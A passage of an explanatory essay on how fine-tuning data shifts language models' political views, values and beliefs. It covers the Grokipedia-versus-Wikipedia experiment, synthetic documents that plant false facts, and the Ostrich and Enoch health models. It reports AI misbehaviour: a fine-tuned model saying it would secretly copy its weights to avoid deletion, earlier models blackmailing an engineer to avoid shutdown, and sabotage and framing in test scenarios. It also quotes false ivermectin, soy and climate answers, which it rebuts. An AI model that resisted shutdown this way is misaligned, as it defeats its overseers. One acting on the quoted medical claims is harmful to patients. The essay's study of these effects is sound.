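The QLoRA settings were identical, with added matrices of rank 16 and a single pass through the text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The smaller model trained on about 165 million tokens and the larger on about 172 million. The fine-tuned models then took part in the same kind of debates as the original models. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers indicate a gap in favour of left-leaning users.

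| Model | Untouched | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 (13.3 to 19.2) | +13.1 (10.9 to 15.3) | −1.2 (−3.5 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 (11.8 to 16.7) | +8.6 (6.6 to 10.7) | +0.1 (−0.9 to 1.2) |

Training on Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia lowered the gap by 14.4 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger, differences far too large to be chance variation between propositions. Grokipedia seems to have removed the gap in both models. Elbouanani and colleagues go further and write that the smaller model's preference reversed, but the adjusted figure of −1.2 doesn't establish that because its confidence interval includes zero.

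Fine-tuning on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap relative to the original models, by 3.1 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger. If any political encyclopedia would have done the same, Grokipedia's slant does not explain that part of its effect, which is a little under a fifth of the total in the smaller model and two fifths in the larger. The rest depends on which encyclopedia was used.

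Koch and Posztos's findings suggest how this could happen. If Grokipedia describes conservatives more sympathetically than Wikipedia does, and Democrats about the same, then its text more often has the narrator, rather than a quoted politician, give conservative reasons. A model trained on that text may then treat such reasons as more acceptable when a user offers them. This is only a guess, since nobody has tested which articles, or which features of them, caused the change.

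### What the swap isolates

At each model size, the Wikipedia and Grokipedia models started from the same weights, were trained on text about the same subjects with the same settings, and took the same test. The difference between them must come from the text, apart from any chance effects of a single training run. This is much stronger evidence of cause than Ceron and colleagues' correlations.

The confidence intervals reflect variation across the 62 propositions but not across training runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to chance. The agreement between the two model sizes makes chance a less likely explanation.

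The experiment measures a model's receptiveness to speakers rather than its own opinions. A model could become more willing to accept a conservative's argument and still give the same answer as before when nobody argues with it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) scores fine-tuned models on their own answers to the Political Compass Test. Elbouanani and colleagues' procedure also records the model's first answer to each proposition, so it could show whether those answers moved as well, but the published comparison of the two encyclopedias covers only adoption.

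The gap can also be zero because the model accepts more arguments from the right, fewer from the left, or very few from anyone. The paper's chart for the smaller model shows adoption for each orientation relative to that model's average, so it shows that acceptance tilted towards radical-right users after training on Grokipedia, but not whether the model accepted more or fewer arguments overall.

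A gap of zero, where a model adopts left-leaning and right-leaning users' arguments equally often, is fair only if the arguments are equally good. The researchers had people check that the generated arguments were of comparable quality, which helps, but those judgments can also be politically biased. The original Qwen3 did not treat the two sides equally, and someone who thinks Wikipedia and most language models lean left could reasonably call the Grokipedia result a correction. The gaps of 13.1 and 8.6 points that remained after training on Wikipedia are not a neutral baseline either.

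How far the result extends to other models is unknown. The original gap appeared in both Qwen and Llama models, but Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tuned only Qwen3. They also warn against treating the Grokipedia versions as copies of Grok. Grok wrote the articles, but xAI built Grok from a different base model with different data, so a Chinese model like Qwen3 won't necessarily behave like Grok after training on 52,304 of them.

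The two sets of articles differ in more than politics. Grokipedia's text is machine-written, usually longer and harder to read, and has fewer references for its length. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to an argument, and matching the articles by subject does not remove them.

Extra control corpora would help separate these explanations. The researchers could train a third copy on the same amount of Wikipedia text about chemistry or football. If the gap again narrowed by 3 to 6 points, the effect of Wikipedia's political articles would probably come from further training in general. They could also have a model other than Grok rewrite the same 52,304 Wikipedia articles at Grokipedia's length, without asking it to change their slant. If training on those articles closed the gap too, machine-written prose would be a better explanation than Grokipedia's politics. If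 the gap stayed near the Wikipedia figure, the case for political content would be much stronger. Koch and Posztos lacked the same comparison, so they could not tell whether other language models would write biographies as Grok does.

### Earlier partisan fine-tunes

Researchers had already shown that openly partisan text can shift a model's political leanings. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) measured the leanings of models trained on partisan news and Reddit posts, using an economic and a social axis. The models' leanings reinforced the polarisation in their training text. Feng and colleagues then built hate speech and misinformation detectors from such models and found that the leanings affected what the detectors flagged. A website that uses such a detector could therefore moderate content with a political slant, even if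 it never asks the software a political question.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, David Rozado (2024) tried to give three models particular political leanings by training them through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Each model made two passes through its training texts. Some of these texts were synthetic, such as the left-leaning answers to political questions that GPT-3.5 wrote for the left-wing model. Rozado then gave all three models four political orientation tests.

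| Model | Texts | Tokens | Movement on the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | 34,434 | 7.6 million | Left |
| RightWingGPT | 31,848 | 6.8 million | Right |
| DepolarizingGPT | 14,293 | 17.1 million | Closer to neutral on average |

The left-wing and right-wing models moved by similar amounts in opposite directions. A model that scores near the centre of these tests can be as much a product of source selection as one at the edge. Rozado also had to choose texts for the third model, which trained on more than twice as many tokens as either partisan model, in far longer pieces (about 1,200 tokens each on average, against a little over 200).

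*PoliTune* (2024) describes a way to turn partisan posts into training data with little human writing. For the right-leaning set, Llama 3 received a conservative post, wrote an instruction that the post would answer, and then wrote an alternative answer in line with the Democratic Party's views. Unlike the pairs in the standard preference data that Bhatia and colleagues studied, the two answers differ mainly in their politics, so preference training on them can target a model's positions directly.

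All these projects used text chosen or written for its political direction, and Rozado's needed little of it. RightWingGPT was trained on a total of about 13.6 million tokens over two passes, a twelfth of the amount used for the smaller Qwen3 model. These amounts don't show which material has the stronger effect, since the base models and tests were different. The encyclopedia experiment extends the earlier work to a more ordinary choice. A developer might pick Grokipedia because it is large and covers recent politicians at length, with no wish to change how a model treats conservatives. Elbouanani and colleagues' results suggest that the model's treatment of them could change anyway, which would be unintended value injection. A developer who picked Wikipedia for similar reasons would keep most of the gap that Qwen3 already had.

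## How far a taught fact or value spreads

Elbouanani and colleagues trained models on political articles and tested them on political arguments, so the test stayed close to the subject of the training texts. Researchers have found that fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's answers only on the subject it was trained on, and sometimes on other subjects too. A model fine-tuned on books about nutrition, for example, might answer differently only about nutrition, or also about medicine, politics, and right and wrong.

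### Eighty texts about values

OpenAI made an early attempt to teach a model values with a small set of texts. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose eight sensitive categories and wrote a position for each. Their position on human characteristics was that the model should oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. They based the positions on US and international human rights law, which they describe as the lens they "felt able to model".

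They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy (one asks why San Francisco doesn't build more housing). The other ten targeted categories in which GPT-3 had done badly, and for these the writer worked from an outline. Solaiman and Dennison checked the broad answers and edited any that didn't fit the positions. The dataset is at most about 27,000 words.

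After fine-tuning, the models answered new questions from the same eight categories, and human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the positions. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals in every category, and the largest models improved most. On most standard tests of ability, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy. A control model trained on passages from books and Wikipedia also became less toxic, but by a smaller amount, so some of the improvement came from training on good prose of any kind.

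The raters worked from a guide to the positions, so a high score shows that the model agreed with two OpenAI employees, but not that the positions were right. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) similarly argues that the values and experience of the engineers, writers and evaluators matter in PALMS.

A separate test hints at how the training spread. Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases such as "She was very" and recorded the most common descriptive words. For women, these changed from "Mom" and words for anatomy to "Independent", but also to "Tomboy". For Jewish people, "Intelligence", which is another stereotype, replaced derogatory words and references to genocide. Solaiman and Dennison call these new biases. Eighty texts were enough to change the model in the intended direction, but they did not control all the other changes.

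### How synthetic documents plant a fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates pretraining more closely. The curator has a language model write thousands of documents that presuppose some claim, then trains the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

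The process begins with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model lists the kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific ideas for each kind, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs about $80 per fact.

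The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and exclude it from the loss. They also mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, then train the model on the whole mixture with LoRA. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the planted fact when people ask about something else.

Repeating a claim is a weak sign of believing it, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether planted facts behave like knowledge from pretraining. They tested 24 facts in three ways:

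- Generality: does the model use the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- Robustness: does it keep to the fact after a warning that its training included something false, or after another model has argued against it for four turns?
- Internal representation: does a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and has learned to tell true statements from false ones, classify the planted fact as true?

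Most planted facts did well on all three tests. Llama models that had only read the claim in a system prompt also used it in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training models to accept whatever facts the prompt lists. Those models still abandoned the facts more easily than models trained on documents.

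Plausibility made a large difference. The probability that a model gave to the false answer before training was a good predictor of how well the planting would work. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter version of the classifier test, only the most plausible falsehoods, all about recent events, were indistinguishable from true statements.

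Variety in the documents made the facts spread. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to write them. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to make the model state the fact when asked directly, but the model needed varied documents to apply the fact consistently in tasks several steps removed from it.

The apparent authority of the sources hardly mattered. Replacing the fictional people and institutions in the documents with famous ones made no difference, and neither did removing all names and affiliations. However, replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that models learn more from reliable sources, but in their experiment a source showed its reliability by agreeing with the rest of the training data, not by having a famous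 name. A curator who wants a model to learn a claim apparently gains more from stating it clearly and consistently than from attributing it to someone respected.

These results are about facts. Slocum and colleagues note that planting a normative belief may be different, and they did not try it.

### Teaching a model that AIs are moral persons

In 2026 another researcher used the same method on a claim with obvious moral consequences. The documents were set in an imaginary 2027 in which a prestigious research consortium had concluded that the most advanced language models are moral persons, whose interests create obligations for the companies that use them. The researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 of these documents, three times over, without mixing in any ordinary web pages.

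The fine-tuned model did well on most of Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief. The researcher then asked it 50 questions about a story in which an AI steals bitcoin from its user and says it deserves payment for degrading work. The fine-tuned model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, while the original model almost never did. Putting the description of the imaginary 2027 in the original model's prompt had an even larger effect.

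Results from longer conversations were more mixed. Another language model, acting as an auditor, took the fine-tuned model through seven scenarios, five times each. In an interview about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, although the imaginary report covered only eleven models from 2027, and Qwen3 was not among them. In one conversation it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. Its belief in the consortium was also much less stable than its scores on the belief tests suggested. Under questioning, it sometimes admitted that it had made the consortium up, then insisted again that it was real.

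Five of the other scenarios put the model to work in a company, where it had to carry on with a task as its own shutdown approached, delete a long-running AI system, or divide resources between a human and an AI. There it behaved much like the original. (In the seventh scenario the fine-tuned model kept inventing the results of software tools, which made the comparison useless.)

The researcher suspects that the model needs a cue, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon", before it applies what it learned. This fits the results, because the belief tests often contained such cues and the workplace scenarios mostly did not. Another possible explanation is that someone can think AIs are moral persons and still think an AI should do its job and accept being shut down. The documents gave the model a conclusion about the status of AIs but didn't say what an AI should do about it, so the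 lesson may not have implied some of the changes that failed to appear.

### Text that asserts and text that describes

A small research group tested whether the way a text is written affects how well it teaches a value. The group wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, each pair differing in one feature. In a pair that varies moral vocabulary, one passage says there is a moral duty to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts and that neglecting them is cruel. The other says there is a protocol for removing them because they cause obstruction and contamination.

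The training data covered ten features, with 100 pairs for each. The group trained separate copies of two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on each side of each feature, and repeated every run five times. The test had 50 questions, each with two possible answers, and the group measured which answer each model gave the higher probability. Both answers to the question about cage-free eggs stated that caged hens suffer, but one concluded that cage-free is the right choice and the other that the costs outweigh the gains.

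Compared with their partner texts, texts with moral vocabulary, severe harm, a story-like structure or an immediate "right now" setting moved both models towards the pro-animal answer. Emotional words, praise and expressions of certainty had a clear effect in that direction only in the smaller Llama. Hedged claims and concrete sensory detail moved both models the other way. The group concludes that models learn a position from text that asserts it, and that text which only describes a scene weakens that position.

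That summary fits some of the features better than others. The story-like passages helped, even though a passage in which a crew member opens a panel and spots an animal contains no claim. The pro-animal test answers also tend to be flat statements, while the alternatives tend to concede a point before a "but". Training on hedged text might make any cautious sentence more probable, whether or not it is pro-animal. The group acknowledges this difference in style.

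Before any fine-tuning, Llama already preferred the taught, pro-animal answer on 77% of the questions and Mistral on 59%, although with only 50 questions Mistral's figure could be chance. Most of the fine-tuned Llama models ended up below 77%, including many trained on passages with features that helped. The passages with only three of the features raised Llama's score above its starting point. For Llama, the experiment therefore mostly measured how well different kinds of text preserve a stance the model already had. The group attributes the drop to 100 short passages on one narrow subject partly overwriting what the model had learned from a much broader corpus. A curator could therefore weaken a value by training on a small set of texts that support it.

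### Narrow material with broad effects

Other fine-tunes have had much broader effects than their makers would expect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025), a model trained on archaic bird names went on to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Old names are good evidence of when the writer lived, and the model seems to have adopted the writer's period along with the names, though nothing in the list instructed it to. Unlike a model trained only on old texts, it had learned about the modern world in pretraining.

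*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports the same kind of spread from material that a business might really use. The researchers wrote 200 questions about economics and had them answered from a free-market, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were dry and factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation screening. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on each set and then asked about other subjects. A language model scored the political lean of each reply from 0 to 1, and the shift on a question is

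Δ = average score after training − average score before training

Outside economics, the free-market answers moved the model an average of 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning answers moved it an average of 0.168 to the left. The shifts appeared in replies about criminal justice, the environment, and even holidays and food. Replies to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right.

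The smaller datasets had more surprising effects. Fifty answers for human resources departments tended to explain individual complaints in structural terms, and training on them moved the model 0.152 to the left. Training on 100 answers about music moved it to the right if the answers favoured country music and to the left if they favoured pop, indie and hip-hop.

Tone alone can change how credulous a model is. One dataset contained accurate food safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. A model trained on plain versions of the same advice became slightly more sceptical of dubious claims about health and other subjects. The model trained on the wellness versions became much more credulous, and its score for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

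The size of these effects depends on the model and the test. In Gemma 3, a smaller open model, the economics answers moved the average by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. GPT-4.1's partisan score changed little on an outside set of opinion questions, falling from 0.05 to 0.01 after the free-market training and rising from 0.05 to 0.07 after the left-leaning training. The most extreme replies mostly came in response to leading questions. They included a defence of political violence from the left-leaning model and claims about race and IQ from a free-market one. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data removed most of the rightward shift but only about half of the leftward one.

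A likely explanation is that the model learns what sort of author would write such texts and then writes more like that author on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives causal evidence for this in a related case, where training on bad advice or similar material in one area makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers found a small set of directions in the model's internal activations, present before any fine-tuning, that represents a kind of persona. Removing those directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Nobody has yet shown that political lean or a nineteenth-century outlook spreads through the same mechanism.

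### A developer as its own authority

Anthropic has tried to get this kind of spread on purpose. Its chosen authority is a "constitution" it wrote to set out how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to prevent a behavior Anthropic had found in earlier models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

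| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with Claude explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues' first dataset contained thousands of examples of the right behaviour in situations very like the test, but it helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. A dataset of Claude advising users who faced dilemmas worked as well as the largest of the other sets with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though Claude itself faced the dilemma in the other sets. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. Claude wrote the advice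 and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, close to the original rate.

They also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well and think through their decisions. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to behave better, which suggests that they learned more than how to recite it. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully absorbed what they were taught.

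Kutasov and colleagues show that a model can learn to act on a developer's text in situations the text does not mention. The method would presumably also work for a developer with a different constitution. As with PALMS, the organisation that chose the values also designed the tests.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, found much less spread. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AIs that face a choice and behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected. In ordinary conversations, the two sets of documents had mostly similar effects, and on one benchmark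 the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. On tasks where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

Explaining the reasons for good behaviour does not by itself account for why Anthropic's documents worked, because OpenAI's also explained why the AI rejected the alternative. OpenAI also used far more text, about 340 million tokens. Anthropic's documents described Claude by name and set out its whole character, while OpenAI's were about various fictional AIs. Kutasov and colleagues report that the effect of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning (training by reward), but this later training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its test of persistence was harder.

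Some doubt also comes from within Anthropic. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the team that studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's account is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports the best results from many attempts and includes some clear failures. But it suggests that the successes are not yet typical, and that a developer cannot assume its values have spread without testing far from the training data.

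### Why some lessons spread and others stay put

The sharpest conflict in this evidence is between the economics answers and the documents about moral persons. Two hundred short answers about economics changed a model's replies about crime and holidays, while thousands of documents about the rights of AIs left its behaviour at work almost unchanged. The amount of text cannot explain this difference. The economics answers were examples of the model itself speaking, and they gave a consistent impression of the speaker. The moral-persons documents reported a consortium's conclusions, so a model could learn what the consortium had concluded without itself changing.

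*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives this explanation some support. The researchers trained models to behave in a certain way while playing a role, such as a playful mentor or a competitor, and measured how far the behaviour stayed confined to that role. In all nine conditions, the behaviour spread more widely if they first trained the model to answer in the role much as it normally would. For a habit of cheating on tasks, learned in the competitor role, the measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. What a model learns in a role seems more likely to spread beyond it when the role is close to the model's usual character.

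One result that fits less well is that the economics answers had a weaker effect when the researchers rewrote them in the friendly tone of an ordinary chatbot, which is presumably closer to GPT-4.1's usual character. A familiar tone may give the model little information about a new author, and so less to generalise. A cleaner test would teach the same view to two copies of a model with the same amount of text, one through reports of what experts concluded and the other through the model's own answers, and then test both in the same conversations.

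Curators have few good ways to keep a change confined to its subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that the more a model learns of a behaviour in one area, the more of it appears in others, and that this relationship is similar across model families and sizes. Adjusting the usual training settings therefore reduces the spread only by reducing how much the model learns. Training only the last three layers worked better, and could preserve the taught behaviour without the unsafe spread.

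Prompting can also give some warning of this spread before fine-tuning. In the economics experiment, putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt usually shifted its answers on other subjects in the same direction as fine-tuning did. The shifts were much smaller, though, and on some subjects the prompted model did not move at all while the fine-tuned one moved a lot.

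## Ostrich and Enoch, models built on dissenting health advice

Emin Temiz, who develops Ostrich, is counting on lessons to spread in this way. In spring 2025 he wrote about the finding that fine-tuning a model on harmful code makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. He thought this might be good news, because a model that learned good things in a few areas might improve in others too. Kutasov and colleagues later showed that something like this is possible, but it doesn't help with the harder problem of finding texts that are right.

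Temiz thinks he has found some, and so does Mike Adams, the American founder of the alternative health site Natural News, who has built models called Neo and Enoch. Both men believe mainstream models lack important knowledge about herbs, nutrition and self-reliance. Their projects are separate, but Temiz thinks well enough of the Neo models to use them as a standard when he scores other companies' models.

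### The texts behind Ostrich

Temiz began with the filtered Nostr posts, which dated from early 2024. In *Building a Beneficial AI* (2025), he writes that he found the posts on money, free speech and nutrition exceptional and was surprised by how easily they changed a model's ideas. He then added writers from other platforms, including people whom Twitter had banned and later readmitted. He also asks a few friends for their favourite sources of wisdom. *Ostrich 27B* now lists subjects including medicinal herbs, fasting, faith, healing, bitcoin, gardening, preparedness and relationships.

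He says he wants to free people from the "shackles of modern life". He argues that AI companies chase scores in mathematics and coding while nobody works on discernment, and that training on everything produces the median view, which is mediocre. He goes by etemiz on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On the first model card, he describes the training data as "Mostly what makes sense to me", with some books and videos, including some videos that YouTube had banned. He warns that the answers will often be unreliable.

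Temiz gives faith a special role in training. He uses more than 50 questions to test how religious a model's answers are, and he may undo a round of training if the score drops. He doesn't think a model can really believe anything. He reasons that religious people are on average good for others and tend to stay truthful, so their writing should make a model more beneficial, and that faith is easy to measure. But the score doesn't test the rest of this argument. A round of training can make a model more religious and less accurate about medicine, and the faith score would still improve.

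The religious texts also affect answers about biology. Temiz asked whether a human cell could exist without a designer. Google's Gemma 3 answered that it could, through evolution. After Temiz's fine-tuning, it answered, "No, complexity implies design, not random chance." Natural selection isn't random chance, so the second answer leaves out the main scientific explanation.

Temiz usually includes everything a chosen person has said, without sorting the good ideas from the bad, and expects individual biases to cancel out. That would work if the biases differed, but people whom one curator picked for being religious, independent-minded and interested in natural health probably share quite a few of them.

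### Breeding a model for its answers

The first large Ostrich was a fine-tune of Llama 3 70B. Temiz, posting on Nostr as "someone", reported that users downloaded it about 200,000 times in a year. In May 2025 he released a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that he had trained by a method resembling selective breeding.

Each of etemiz's graphics cards trained a copy of the model with QLoRA on a different set of texts, mostly by plain next-word prediction. He scored the resulting models and picked some for another round, and higher scores raised a model's chance of selection. An age penalty favoured models with more training. Occasionally he merged several of the best by averaging their weights, which seemed to stop them from repeating words endlessly. He also automated the choice of datasets. His stated goal was a higher score on his own AHA leaderboard "as fast as possible".

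The July 2026 Ostrich is an average of two earlier fine-tunes, one of Qwen 3.5 and one of Qwen 3.6. Featherless' *Ostrich 27B Qwen3.8 260815* (2026), a hosting company's summary of the next month's version, reports that Temiz extracted the changes fine-tuning had made to those two models, as LoRA matrices, and added them to the newer Qwen 3.8. A curator can apparently transfer a model's acquired views to its successor without training on the texts again, which makes it even harder for an outsider to trace an answer to its source.

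### Adams's corpus and the claim to reality

In late 2023, Adams promised a free model, trained on millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors, that people could run on their own computers. The surgeon David Gorski quotes the announcement in Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023). Adams had earlier scanned over 1,000 books for a nutrition website and built a system for analysing papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research.

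Gorski's first objection was that millions of documents are too few for a chatbot. That is true of pretraining but not of fine-tuning, as Solaiman and Dennison showed with 80 texts. His other objection was that Adams would train on his own websites, which sell supplements and survival supplies alongside the advice. Gorski had no inside knowledge of the corpus and his tone is contemptuous, but neither affects the conflict of interest he describes.

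Enoch appeared in July 2025. Adams wrote on his Brighteon channel that it cost less than $2 million, took about 20 months, and was the only AI engine "trained on reality". That October he released Enoch 2.0 at a new site, BrightU.AI, with a "wellness coach" that he said knows more about health than any human doctor. He described the corpus as millions of pages in one post and as hundreds of millions in another.

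None of these posts gives a rule for deciding which papers enter the corpus. The launch post lists subjects on which Enoch would help journalists, including "the stolen 2020 election" and "the truth about mercury, glyphosate, pesticides". This list states several conclusions before any research begins, which suggests that Adams selects sources by their conclusions. It doesn't prove this, since a curator could hold these opinions and still keep papers that contradict them.

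His published example on climate change began with the prompt "Explain in detail why climate change is a junk science hoax." Enoch's response repeated the claim and listed nine reasons. One was that global temperatures had not risen for two decades. In fact, the ten warmest years on record all came after 2014. Another was that solar activity had increased in recent decades, but satellites have measured no upward trend in the sun's output since the late 1970s. The response also included the claim that the hoax serves a plan to reduce the world's population.

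The prompt asked for only one side, so the example reveals less about Enoch's factual stance than a neutral question would. It does show that Enoch accepts a false premise. In another example, Adams asked how the deep state had tried to destroy General Michael Flynn "under Joe Biden". Enoch's output attributed the prosecution to Biden, although prosecutors charged Flynn in 2017 and Trump pardoned him two months before Biden took office. Enoch also produced the false claim that the judge had cut Roger Stone's prison sentence to 40 days of home confinement, when in fact Trump had commuted the sentence. Adams had no reason to teach his model this error, so it is probably an ordinary hallucination that training on "reality" did not prevent.

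### Some health answers against the medical evidence

Temiz publishes many of his models' answers, so readers can check them. The clearest case is whether ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, is effective against COVID-19. Gemma 3 answered that early data had suggested a benefit but large trials had not confirmed it. By the third version Temiz published, the answer was yes, and the model advised anyone with COVID-19 to try to get the drug. A later version answered, "Yes, but suppressed. Use your wisdom."

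Gemma 3 was right. *Effect of Early Treatment with Ivermectin among Patients with Covid-19* (Reis, Silva et al., 2022) reports the TOGETHER trial, in which doctors in Brazil gave 679 patients ivermectin and 679 a placebo. Of those given ivermectin, 14.7% needed hospital care or a long emergency visit, compared with 16.3% of those given the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The American ACTIV-6 trial tested a higher dose for six days, and patients recovered in a median of 11 days with or without the drug. The best result for ivermectin came from the British PRINCIPLE trial, where people who took it reported recovering about two days sooner, but they knew which treatment they were getting and were no less likely to go to hospital or die.

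The fine-tuned model retained information about these trials. The fifth version described the larger studies as flawed and misinterpreted, and the sixth blamed political and financial pressure from drug companies. Someone who accepts that explanation has a reason to dismiss any future trial too, so the training changed more than a single answer.

Answers about soy took longer to change. Over about two months, Temiz's models went from "Yes, but with nuance" on whether soy is a healthy alternative to meat to a flat no in the eighth version, which warned of disrupted hormones and a higher risk of breast cancer. *Neither soy nor isoflavone intake affects male reproductive hormones* (Reed, Camargo and colleagues, 2021) pooled 41 clinical studies and found no effect on men's testosterone or oestrogen levels. One of its authors worked for an institute funded by the soy industry, but anyone can check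 the pooled studies. *Soy Food Intake and Breast Cancer Survival* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2009) followed 5,042 Chinese women who had already had breast cancer. Those who ate the most soy had fewer recurrences and deaths than those who ate the least. This was an observational study, so it can't prove that soy protects anyone, but its findings are hard to reconcile with the model's warning.

PickaBrain, a chatbot that runs newer versions of Temiz's model, gives similarly short answers. When asked whether anti-vaxxers are responsible for the return of vaccine-preventable diseases, it said they are not. But *Association Between Vaccine Refusal and Vaccine-Preventable Diseases in the United States* (Phadke, Bednarczyk and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 1,416 measles cases and found that more than half of the patients had no record of vaccination. Of the 574 who could have had the vaccine but didn't,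 405 had non-medical exemptions. Gemma 3 answered "Yes", which is also too simple, because whooping cough has returned among vaccinated people too as their immunity fades.

PickaBrain also advised diabetics to avoid sweets. This is stricter than current guidance, which allows sugar within a planned diet. Following the advice without exception could be dangerous, because people who take insulin need fast-acting sugar when their blood glucose falls too low.

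Some of PickaBrain's other answers are closer to the evidence. Its claim that organic food is healthier has some support, because organic food has lower pesticide residues, though a 2012 review of 237 studies found no strong evidence that it is more nutritious. Another answer was that egg whites are not the healthier choice for people watching their cholesterol. The yolk contains all of an egg's cholesterol, but eating it raises most people's blood cholesterol only modestly.

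Temiz's training improved the answer in at least one case. When asked whether it would sacrifice human life to advance scientific knowledge, Gemma 3 replied, "Yes, sometimes". The fine-tuned model refused, which agrees with the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics. The training produced both good and bad changes, as it had in the first Ostrich. Temiz says the fine-tuned answers are better on average. The published examples are too few to test that claim, but the errors on medical questions are serious.

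### A leaderboard that measures agreement

Temiz supports his claim with the AI–Human Alignment (AHA) leaderboard. He asks each model about 1,000 questions, most of them controversial and worded so that a good answer starts with yes or no. Two other language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, then compare its answers with those of reference models that he treats as the ground truth. According to *The AHA Indicator* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the leaderboard, a similar answer earns +1 and a different one −1.

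*AHA Leaderboard* names four references:

- a model that Temiz trained only on Nostr posts
- PickaBrain, for which he and a few friends choose the sources
- Adams's Neo models, which he believes are learning "the correct viewpoints" on health and herbs
- Satoshi 7B, a bitcoin model that he also uses for health, because "Bitcoiners care about their health it seems"

The references are a much bigger problem than the use of language models as judges, because nothing in the procedure checks whether the references' answers are true. The judges only have to decide whether two answers match, which is fairly easy when both begin with yes or no, and Temiz reports that the two judges give very similar results.

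Ten questions with known answers are enough to see the effect. Suppose the reference model gets seven right and three wrong.

| Model tested | Correct answers | Agreement with the reference | Average score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all ten | 10 | 70% | 40 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 7 | 100% | 100 |
| Copy that has corrected one mistake | 8 | 90% | 80 |

The perfect model comes last. For a model that already agrees with the reference, every correction lowers its score.

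Temiz also removes uncontroversial questions over time and adds controversial ones, to show differences of opinion better. Suppose he removes four uncontroversial questions from the seven that the reference got right. The perfect model now agrees on three questions out of six and scores 50%, while the copy still scores 100%. The removed questions also have the easiest answers to verify, so without them it is harder to notice that the reference is unreliable.

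The ivermectin answers are a real example of this problem. Temiz explains that when the model's answer changed, its score on that question rose from −1 to +1. On the leaderboard, a move away from the trial evidence counted as an improvement in human alignment.

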